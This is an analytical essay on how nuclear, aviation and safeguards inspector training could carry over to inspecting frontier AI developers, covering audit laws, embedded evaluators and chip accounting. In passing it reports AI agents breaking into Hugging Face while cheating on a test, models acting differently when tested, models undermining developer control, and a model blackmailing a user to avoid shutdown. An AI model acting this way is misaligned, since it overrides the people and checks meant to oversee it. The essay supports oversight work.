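In July 2018 an inspector on the three-person board for the Gulfstream GVII, a business jet, told a manager that the other two members hadn't completed the training required to issue type ratings. The manager told all three to carry on. The inspector then complained to the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, alleging that the manager had retaliated and that many inspectors at the aircraft evaluation offices in Long Beach and Seattle also lacked this training. A later version of the complaint added an office in Kansas City. According to the U.S. Office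 of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, the inspector also alleged that unqualified inspectors had conducted hundreds of pilot tests (*Whistleblower Reveals FAA Safety Inspectors Lacked Sufficient Training to Certify Airline Pilots*, 2019).

The FAA's audit office upheld the complaint in February 2019. It found that 16 of the 22 operations inspectors at Long Beach and Seattle hadn't completed the formal course, and at least 11 of them couldn't enrol because they didn't have a flight instructor certificate. The two offices had also failed to compare the training of inspectors who transferred in with what their new jobs required. When the two Gulfstream inspectors joined the board, neither had completed the on-the-job training for issuing that type rating. One of them still issued ratings to the whistleblower and 16 other people, and the whistleblower then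 issued eight more. The auditors also found that managers had retaliated against the whistleblower, for instance by removing them from two boards.

In September 2019 the Special Counsel sided with the whistleblower and extended the criticism to the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators had grounded after two fatal crashes. The Special Counsel said that all three members of the 737 MAX board were among the 16 inspectors without the course, and concluded that the FAA appeared to have misled Congress about its inspectors' training (*FAA misled Congress on Boeing 737 Max, probe finds*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

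The FAA accepted its auditors' recommendations but disputed that the inspectors were unqualified, according to a file that the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) sent to the Special Counsel. The FAA concluded that its rules required either the course or on-the-job training, and that every inspector at the two offices had completed the on-the-job training, except for new ones still in training. It told Congress that the complaint was about a different aircraft and that the 737 MAX inspectors were fully qualified. Fortune (2019) reported that the FAA stood by this after the Special Counsel's findings and denied that the issue had affected decisions about pilot training for the 737 MAX.

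The FAA's defence relies on a badly written rule. Under one paragraph, either kind of training is enough, but the next requires inspectors to complete the listed courses before testing pilots unsupervised. The course in question was listed for general aviation inspectors but not for the air carrier inspectors who usually worked on these boards. FAA officials admitted that the rule was meant to require both kinds of training and promised to rewrite it. The Special Counsel also quoted FAA policy that on-the-job training "does not substitute for required classroom training". The inspectors may have complied with the rule as written, but they lacked training that the FAA itself thought they should have.

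### Missing records at the NRC

In 2025 the NRC's Inspector General checked whether the agency could prove that its staff were qualified. The auditors selected 148 people whose jobs required specific qualifications. They found records for 85 in the agency's two main systems, and division directors produced records for 15 more. The directors had no record for seven others and reported that the remaining 41 were still in training.

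The auditors gave no opinion on whether those seven were qualified, since all of them had years of technical experience. They also did not report that the 41 trainees were doing work they weren't qualified for. The audit is therefore better evidence of poor record-keeping than of unqualified staff.

It also has little bearing on resident inspectors. The auditors chose the sample because of the risks involved in the work. It consisted of staff from three divisions of the office that licenses reactors, plus security risk analysts in the four regions. The analysts' divisions do some inspection work, but the results can't be used to estimate how many NRC inspectors are unqualified.

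Poor records can still allow unqualified people to inspect. When NRC headquarters lends staff to a region for an inspection, the region confirms their qualifications by email, phone or word of mouth because it has no central database. In an Inspector General survey of NRC staff, about two-thirds of respondents said they kept track of their own refresher training, and a quarter said they got no reminders. Only 26% of staff replied, so these proportions may not be typical. The central tracking that the NRC began in 2025 should help with both problems if the agency keeps it up to date.

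### Whether missing training led to missed defects

The FAA cases provide no direct evidence that undertrained inspectors passed pilots they should have failed. GAO didn't evaluate the quality of the flight checks in 1989. In the whistleblower case, the auditors examined the inspectors' qualifications but didn't retest the pilots. The Special Counsel said the lack of training put the flying public at risk, but didn't identify a bad decision that resulted from it.

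The FAA's evidence that the missing training did no harm is also weak. When the FAA temporarily waived the requirements in February 2019, it argued that air carrier inspectors had done this work for some time with "no noticed increase in accidents/incidents". Accidents are rare and have many causes, so a modest decline in the quality of pilot testing might not cause a noticeable increase.

GAO also mentioned an accident in April 1988, when 18 feet of an Aloha Airlines jet's fuselage tore away over Hawaii. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the FAA had contributed by failing to evaluate the airline's maintenance programme properly or require inspections of cracks in the fuselage. That year the FAA's maintenance and avionics inspectors completed only 1,045 of 2,320 planned training places. But GAO didn't show that the inspectors responsible for Aloha had missed any training,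 or that a course would have led them to find the problem.

The best evidence comes from Region II, which began using qualified inspectors in 2021, most of them borrowed from headquarters and one from another region. In 16 inspections of cask loading over two years, they found six violations and at least 12 minor violations or other problems. One plant, for example, had left the safety criteria for its spent-fuel crane out of its maintenance procedure. An NRC official told the Inspector General that most of the violations had existed before 2021, so earlier inspectors probably had a chance to find them.

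The new inspectors were better trained, but they also followed the whole procedure and covered all five main subjects, including welding, cranes and radiation protection, whereas earlier inspections had sometimes covered only one. With 100 hours instead of 17, even an unqualified inspector might have found some of the problems that were missed. The Inspector General didn't compare the results with those of other regions, which would have helped to separate the effects of training and time.

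The Inspector General found no immediate safety concern at the storage sites. But plants in Region II loaded 123 casks in 2018 and 2019 alone, and as of February 2023, a significant number of the casks loaded since 2012 still hadn't been properly inspected, so nobody knows how many defects the resident inspectors missed.

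## What an inspector of frontier AI would do

When the NRC redesigned its training, it began by asking experienced resident inspectors what the job involves. A government that wanted to inspect AI developers would have no inspectors to ask, so it would have to work out the tasks from the rules developers must follow and from what outside testers already do. By December 2026 private groups were doing parts of several of these tasks, but mostly under agreements that gave the developer a lot of control over what the groups saw.

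### Eight tasks

Most of the tasks below correspond to something in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, or in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. The access and results given for each task are suggestions.

| Task | Access needed | Adequate result |
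|---|---|---|
| Check that the developer follows its safety framework | The framework without redactions, and dated records of decisions | Evidence, for each promise, that the developer kept or broke it |
| Rerun or witness safety tests | The model with and without safeguards, its raw reasoning, and the test code | A repeatable score and the conditions behind it |
| Examine training and deployment records | Training data, intermediate versions of the model, and logs of internal use | An account of what the model did before release, including any gaps in the records |
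| Verify computing use | Chip counts, job logs and power records | A total that matches the declared training runs within a stated error |
| Check the security of model weights | Access lists, logs and permission for a test attack | A list of who could copy the weights, and whether anyone would notice |
| Interview staff and receive complaints | Private conversations with any employee | Corroborated claims that don't expose the source |
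| Respond to incidents | Prompt notice, intact logs and the staff involved | The cause, the extent and any similar cases |
| Write findings | The right to keep evidence | A conclusion that a second inspector would reach from the same evidence |

### Checking promises and repeating tests

A *safety framework* is a developer's published account of how it will manage catastrophic risks. Starting in January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have one. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

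Each developer writes its own framework, so an inspector would mostly check whether the developer kept its own promises. Suppose a developer promises to test each model for its ability to help make biological weapons before staff use it extensively. The inspector would compare the date the test finished with the date extensive use began. If the framework doesn't define "extensively", the developer can dispute when that use began, and the inspector should report the missing definition too.

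Repeating a test requires more than the public version of a model. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026), a research non-profit, received the finished model and a "railfree" version. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before answering, and received answers to a questionnaire about risks. Even with this access, METR warned that its measurement of the model's software skills depended heavily on the choices it made in analysing the results. An inspector's report would need to explain such choices, because a developer that disliked the result would question them.

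A repeatable score can still be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the specific settings of the test. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. An inspector can usefully confirm the developer's score, but a matching score doesn't show that the model is safe.

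### Records, computing and security

Outside testers have usually seen a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, points out that the problem arose long before the final version. Some risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testers can't check these procedures by questioning the model.

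Inspectors would therefore need training records and logs of internal use. These are enormous, so it helps to start with a specific claim to check. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer makes claims about safety and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them. One claim might be that a model never tried to disable its monitoring during internal use. An inspector could search the logs for such attempts and check whether the logs cover everywhere staff used the model.

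Verifying computing use is closer to accounting. Illinois defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations), including any later fine-tuning. An inspector could estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training achieves 40% of that speed. Together they do 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they reach the threshold in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

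If the developer declared 30 days of training but the logs recorded 90, the other 60 days would be enough to train an undeclared frontier model. The inspector would compare the declaration with the logs much as the IAEA compares a plant's accounts with its uranium. But chips, unlike uranium, can train a model one day and serve customers the next, so the inspector would need to know what each group of chips was doing. A dishonest developer could falsify the job logs. Power records would be a partial check, since they would show that the chips were busy but might not show what they were doing.

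*Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An inspector could check who has permission to copy the weights, then have a colleague try to smuggle out a harmless file of similar size to see whether anyone notices.

Inspectors are a security risk. The Illinois law lets developers restrict an outside auditor's note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on the premises. These restrictions are understandable for weights and trade secrets, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a finding six months later.

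### Staff, incidents and findings

Records show what a company did, but its staff may know what worried people at the time. Workers at a nuclear plant can approach an NRC resident inspector anonymously. By contrast, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's staff there, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI said evaluators could ask to speak to other employees. But someone who wanted to complain about a manager would have to let the company know first, and most people presumably wouldn't.

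An inspector has to hear about an incident before investigating it. Illinois will require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

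A company might not have to report another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which apparently injured nobody. An inspector who relied on required reports could therefore miss the incidents most useful to learn from. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

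Once inspectors know about an incident, they have to work out why it happened. METR's approach is to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This work is slow and depends on the company keeping its logs.

Finally, the inspector has to write a finding that holds up when the company disputes it. The Illinois law's rules for auditors' reports are a reasonable template. The report must explain any material departure from the law's requirements, describe the method and the information the auditors reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor has to sign it. An NRC inspector's report does much the same, but the inspector can compare what happened with detailed technical rules, while an AI inspector would often have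 only the company's own framework.

### Who has the power to inspect

People often use "evaluator", "auditor" and "inspector" loosely. In this table, an evaluator tests models or safeguards with the developer's agreement, an auditor checks compliance with a set of requirements, and an inspector is a public official who can require access.

| Role | Example | Legal power | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
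| Evaluator | METR | None | Not the developer, in METR's case |
| Embedded evaluator | Faculty at Anthropic | None beyond its contract | Anthropic |
| Auditor | Illinois auditors from 2028 | Access to the materials needed for the audit | The developer |
| Inspector | NRC resident inspector | Access to the plant at any time | The government agency |

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers have given it access to models and free use of them. METR still depends on developers in other ways. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol because it contained sensitive information.

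The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, both test advanced models. They employ public officials, but they rely on developers' cooperation, as METR does, and lack the NRC's power to order a company to let them in.

The European Commission's AI Office has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office can evaluate a model only to judge compliance when the documents it has requested aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, so an evaluation is more like an investigation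 than an NRC resident inspector's daily round.

### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with continuing access to its models and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give these evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Later that month both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

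Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. The evaluators' open letter, which has more than 100 signatories, says embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. By that standard, Faculty's parent company isn't independent. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

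In November OpenAI named four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it.
- METR will do two assessments, on alignment (whether models do what people intend) and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
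- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

These projects are small. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site. By contrast, an NRC resident inspector may stay at a plant for years. Goodfire's work also differs from inspection because its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers.

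Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the clearest example of what an embedded evaluator can do. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo gets relevant code and training data, can question intermediate versions of the model, and can see the results of reinforcement learning. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, though not just because it is unflattering.

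OpenAI can also redact the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, describes these terms. It praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, which seems right. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees.

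The companies have a legitimate worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes talks in which the companies considered having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Being watched would make it harder for evaluators to talk frankly with staff. The second rule is easier to defend, but each developer would then need its own team of evaluators.

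Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. A government inspector couldn't accept that condition, because the company could block a damaging finding.

### Auditors under state law

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the state's safety requirements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, who might hope to be hired again the following year.

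The auditor must see all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The state's officials may see less, because the developer sends them a redacted copy of the audit report and the law gives them no explicit right to the full one. Without the full report, they would struggle to check whether a redaction had removed something important.

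California doesn't require frontier developers to have independent audits, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains in its comparison of the state laws. But in September the state passed two laws about auditors. One of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", though no company has to use one. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, for instance over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

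AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, and the public can report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

These laws are much vaguer about competence than about money. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Under California's SB 813, the agency has to consider whether an organisation has staff with "sufficient technical expertise". Neither sets a course, an exam or a minimum number of years' experience. The NRC certifies each inspector, but these laws focus on the organisation, so a firm with a few experts could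 qualify and send less experienced people to do much of the work.

### Resident inspectors, and whether it is too early

Embedded evaluation is the closest thing so far to a proposal for resident inspectors at AI developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) says the idea borrows "not so discreetly" from the nuclear model. Its supporters want outsiders present throughout development because they think some of the worst risks arise before release. Their open letter also calls for several organisations at each company, with different expertise and the freedom to disagree publicly.

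Bak-Coleman objects that many of the 12 organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum share people and funding with each other, and have close ties to the AI industry and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. For example, a METR board member previously advised Transluce. That doesn't show that either group's findings are biased, but if several evaluators come from the same small circle, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A new inspectorate that recruited from them would have the same problem.

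In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory testing of AI models by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The Decoder reports that he based the proposal on the FAA's system, in which aircraft must pass technical inspections before they enter service. Testing before release wouldn't show what happens inside a company during training, so a government might want resident inspectors as well.

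The software industry's main objection is that this is premature. BSA (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813, arguing that California hadn't yet decided which uses of AI need outside verification or what an audit should examine. It added that methods are still developing and vary with the system and the risk, so official approval could lock in the wrong ones. BSA would rather build on international standards and have companies assess the impact of their own high-risk systems.

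Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations get less accurate as systems become more complex. OpenAI says there are no standards for embedded evaluations.

The objection is strong against having inspectors certify that a model is safe, but much weaker against their other tasks. An inspector doesn't need an international standard to establish that a company ran a test later than it promised, or that 400 people could copy the weights when the company believed only 40 could. Self-assessment wouldn't reliably reveal either fact, because the company might not know it or might not want to disclose it.

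BSA also complained that SB 813 sets no minimum experience, track record or accreditation for the auditors it would approve. That is a good reason to set proper qualifications, and a state could start doing so before the science of testing is finished.

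## Which parts of the training transfer to frontier AI

At an AI developer, nuclear, aviation and safeguards inspectors could use most of what they learn about conducting an inspection but very little of what they learn about reactors, aircraft and uranium. An AI inspector would also need some of their other skills, such as choosing what to inspect first, but would have to learn them from different material.

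The NRC's *Inspector Competencies* (2023) divides the job into four areas. The table matches these areas with the training at the other two agencies and with the AI inspection tasks.

| NRC competency area | FAA and IAEA equivalents | AI tasks that need it | How much transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and regulatory processes | FAA courses on aviation regulations; IAEA study of safeguards agreements | Checking safety frameworks, demanding records | Most of the method, but the law is new |
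| Technical expertise | FAA courses on aircraft; IAEA courses on measurement and types of facility | Repeating tests, verifying computing use, checking the security of model weights | Very little, apart from some accounting |
| Regulatory practices | FAA courses on inspecting and investigating; IAEA practice in auditing records | Investigating incidents, writing findings | Most |
| Personal and interpersonal effectiveness | Supervised inspections at both agencies | Interviewing staff, receiving complaints | Nearly all |

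The NRC also lists 24 things for a qualification board to check, such as whether trainees admit when they don't know an answer and recognise the limits of their authority. None mentions a reactor, and the board checks nothing under "technical disciplines", which the trainees' courses have already tested. With new scenarios, a board could use most of the list to examine frontier AI inspectors.

### What transfers with little change

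An NRC apprentice who notices a problem must identify which regulation or licence condition obliges the company to act. An AI inspector would do the same with a law and the developer's own safety framework. Someone would have to write a course on the law, though there isn't much law to teach yet. The IAEA's training is probably the best model, because its recruits learn that their powers vary from State to State, and an AI inspector's powers over the same developer could differ between Illinois and the European Union.

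Inspectors must also be able to show that nobody has altered their evidence. IAEA inspectors use seals for this. An AI inspector who copies a log could compute its *hash*, a short string of characters that changes if anyone edits the file, and have the company sign a record of it. The habit of securing evidence before discussing it with the company carries over, even though the technique is different.

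NRC trainees practise preparing for interviews, asking good questions and calming hostile conversations. These skills don't depend on nuclear power, and AI inspectors would need them too. In an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Taking complaints from staff may be harder at an AI company than at a nuclear plant. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Whatever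 the reason for the dismissals, an inspector would need the NRC's training in protecting a source's identity, and staff would need a way to contact the inspector without using company equipment.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is a good example of a critical written finding. METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. The report relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing. Anthropic or anyone else can check those objections. But an NRC inspector usually has to identify a broken rule, and METR didn't have to because it was reviewing an argument. Evaluators who became inspectors would need practice at this.

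The NRC teaches independence early, through an activity on objectivity and professional conduct in its *Basic Level Training and Qualification Journal* (2025). An AI inspectorate could teach much the same thing, but its conflict-of-interest rules would exclude more of the best-qualified recruits. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they evaluate. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, and some presumably still own shares.

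Conflicts of interest that come from friendships are harder to deal with than those that come from owning shares. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest. METR's review of the risk report suggests that METR can still criticise Anthropic. Even so, a government inspectorate should make recruits disclose such ties, as the NRC does, and should not assign them to inspect companies where they have close friends.

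### What transfers in form only

NRC trainees learn to find their way around a plant before they move there. At an AI developer, most of what an inspector has to find is on computers, including training logs, the code for safety tests and the systems that monitor internal use. The NRC requires trainees to show that they can find work records and problem reports in the nuclear company's computer system, a task that would transfer to AI almost word for word.

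Learning a developer's systems takes time and access. Six METR employees at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site at OpenAI, over three visits. A nuclear plant's layout stays much the same for decades, but an AI developer can replace its internal tools in months, and the inspector would then have to learn the new ones.

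Simulators are useful for training NRC inspectors because engineers understand how a reactor responds to a fault. Nobody can simulate the behaviour of a future AI model that well. An inspectorate could instead build a mock developer, with invented logs, staff and test results, and hide problems for trainees to find. For instance, an hour of monitoring logs might be missing from the day a model copied a password. Instructors would know which problems they had hidden, so they could grade the trainees. But a trainee who did well might still miss a kind of failure that the instructors hadn't thought of.

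AI inspectors would also need a different method for choosing what to inspect. NRC inspectors use probabilistic risk assessment, so if losing a particular pump would greatly raise the chance of damage to the reactor core, they go to see it tested. AI inspectors don't have reliable failure rates for a developer's safeguards. For each of the developer's safety claims, they could still ask how bad it would be if the claim were false and how good the evidence for it is.

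Apollo's assessment at OpenAI tests four such claims, which thezvi quotes. One is that training didn't encourage models to undermine their developers' control, and another is that models haven't tried to do so during internal use. An inspector with only a week might start with internal use, because if that claim is false, a model has already acted against the company. Another good inspector might start with training, and neither could prove the other wrong by calculation.

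### Counting chips as the IAEA counts uranium

Training in nuclear material accounting transfers better than most other technical training because AI chips are easier to count than uranium. These invented figures show a data centre's accounts for a year.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Counted at the last inspection | 50,000 |
| Delivered during the year | +10,000 |
| Sold or moved elsewhere | −4,000 |
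| Failed and scrapped | −250 |
| **Should be present** | **55,750** |
| **Found at this inspection** | **55,275** |
| **Missing** | **475** |

Inaccurate scales can explain a small loss of uranium at a fuel factory, but chips have serial numbers, so the company should be able to account for all 475. The inspector can also check whether the number of failures is plausible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 advanced chips at a supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, 250 failures a year would be normal in a data centre of this size, but 2,500 might mean that the company was recording secret sales as scrap.

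An inspector can check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, much as IAEA inspectors sample drums of uranium. If 1% of the chips are fakes, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are fakes, the chance falls to about 26%.

Inspectors also have to recognise fakes. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

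Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the company's representatives, look for tampering with the labels and test whether the equipment works. A stronger check is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key. Trainees could learn most of this without knowing much about how AI models work.

The accounts won't reveal chips that a developer never declared, but electricity use might. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing the power a data centre should need for its chips with the power it draws. If each chip and its share of the cooling needs 1.5 kilowatts, the 55,275 chips should draw about 83 megawatts, so a site drawing 100 megawatts could have more than 11,000 undeclared chips. The comparison wouldn't help with a data centre that inspectors didn't know about, a problem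 similar to the one the IAEA had with undeclared work in Iraq.

It is also hard to decide how many missing chips should cause alarm. If each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, about 7,900 chips could train a model to Illinois's frontier threshold in a year. The missing 475 would need almost 17 years, so they look harmless by this measure. The number that matters would fall over time, because chips keep getting faster and developers find ways to train models with less computing, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is fairly stable. An inspectorate would have to keep revising its threshold for alarm, and a figure that inspectors learned in training could soon be out of date.

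Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing, so seals and cameras would be most useful if an agreement required some chips to stay switched off, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes in some cases. Physical inspections of data centres are already feasible, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

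### What doesn't transfer

An AI inspector wouldn't need the NRC's courses on reactor types and access to nuclear sites, the FAA's flight training or the IAEA's lessons on measuring radiation. Of the four required courses on the NRC's newer route, only the workshop on the root causes of incidents would be useful without major changes.

AI inspectors would also lack the judgement that comes from decades of operating records. Before an inspection, an NRC apprentice searches the agency's records and the company's problem reports for similar trouble in the past. Many reactors have run for decades, so there is often something to find. A frontier model may be replaced within a year, and its successor may fail in different ways. An inspector who found that a model had deleted a log file would have few earlier cases to help judge whether this was a harmless mistake or a sign of a bigger problem.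 A new inspectorate should start recording such cases immediately, but it would take years to collect enough to be useful.

Computer security is a partial exception, because companies have investigated break-ins for decades. An inspector could use that experience to judge who might be able to steal a model's weights. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that protecting weights requires much better security than protecting chips and may be harder to verify.

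### Whether AI researchers could skip most of the training

An inspectorate that hired AI researchers could leave out much of the technical training, so the researchers might seem ready to start inspecting almost immediately. METR's team, which no inspection academy had trained, had begun work inside Anthropic by mid-October 2026, about a month after Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. METR had already found real weaknesses in Anthropic's risk report.

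Even veterans who join the FAA or the IAEA train for months before they inspect alone. AI researchers may also have technical gaps. Someone who trains models may never have checked a chip's serial number or investigated a break-in. Mother Jones reported that after the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, admitted that they lacked good ways to oversee large numbers of AI agents working together.

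The counterargument is that technical skill isn't inspection skill, and that there is no settled standard to teach. The first claim is clearly right. Researchers can usually choose their questions and publish tentative answers, while inspectors have to connect the evidence to a legal requirement, protect sources and defend their conclusions against the company's lawyers.

There is also good evidence that the standards are weak. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised tests for *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against what people want. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment by Brundage and colleagues that the most demanding level of AI auditing, designed to detect active deception, isn't yet feasible.

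But the institute's criticisms suggest what an inspectorate could teach. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that a model had threatened to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut it down. They had built the scenario to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly to get it, which most press coverage didn't emphasise. A trainee could learn to ask how many versions the researchers tried, what the model did in an ordinary version of the same situation, and what result would have counted against the conclusion. These are normal questions about any experiment, so an inspectorate could teach them without an agreed standard for AI.

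The lack of standards would cause more trouble at the qualification stage. An NRC board can use written rules to judge whether an apprentice has graded a problem correctly. A board for AI inspectors could judge whether a trainee had chosen a sensible test and described its limits, but often couldn't tell whether the conclusion was right. AI researchers could therefore reasonably skip much of the technical training but would need nearly all of the inspection training, and their certificates would guarantee less than an NRC inspector's.

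### How quickly the training would go out of date

One measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this length was doubling about every four months. An NRC trainee has 24 months to qualify, long enough for six doublings. At that rate, if models could complete one-hour tasks when the trainee started, they could complete 64-hour tasks, or about eight working days, by the deadline.

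This estimate extrapolates a trend measured by METR, which warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. The strongest models had already reached that range. From 16 hours, 64-fold growth would mean tasks of 1,024 hours, about half a working year, which METR's current tasks couldn't confirm.

The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024 but about 196 days for that since 2019. Over 24 months, the shorter doubling time would produce almost 300-fold growth and the longer one about 13-fold.

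Longer tasks would make some of an inspector's skills obsolete much faster than others. The times in this table are rough guesses.

| Skill | Useful for | Why it would go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Running a particular capability test | Months | The best models all get close to full marks |
| Reading an agent's whole record of a task | Months | Longer tasks produce more text than a person can read |
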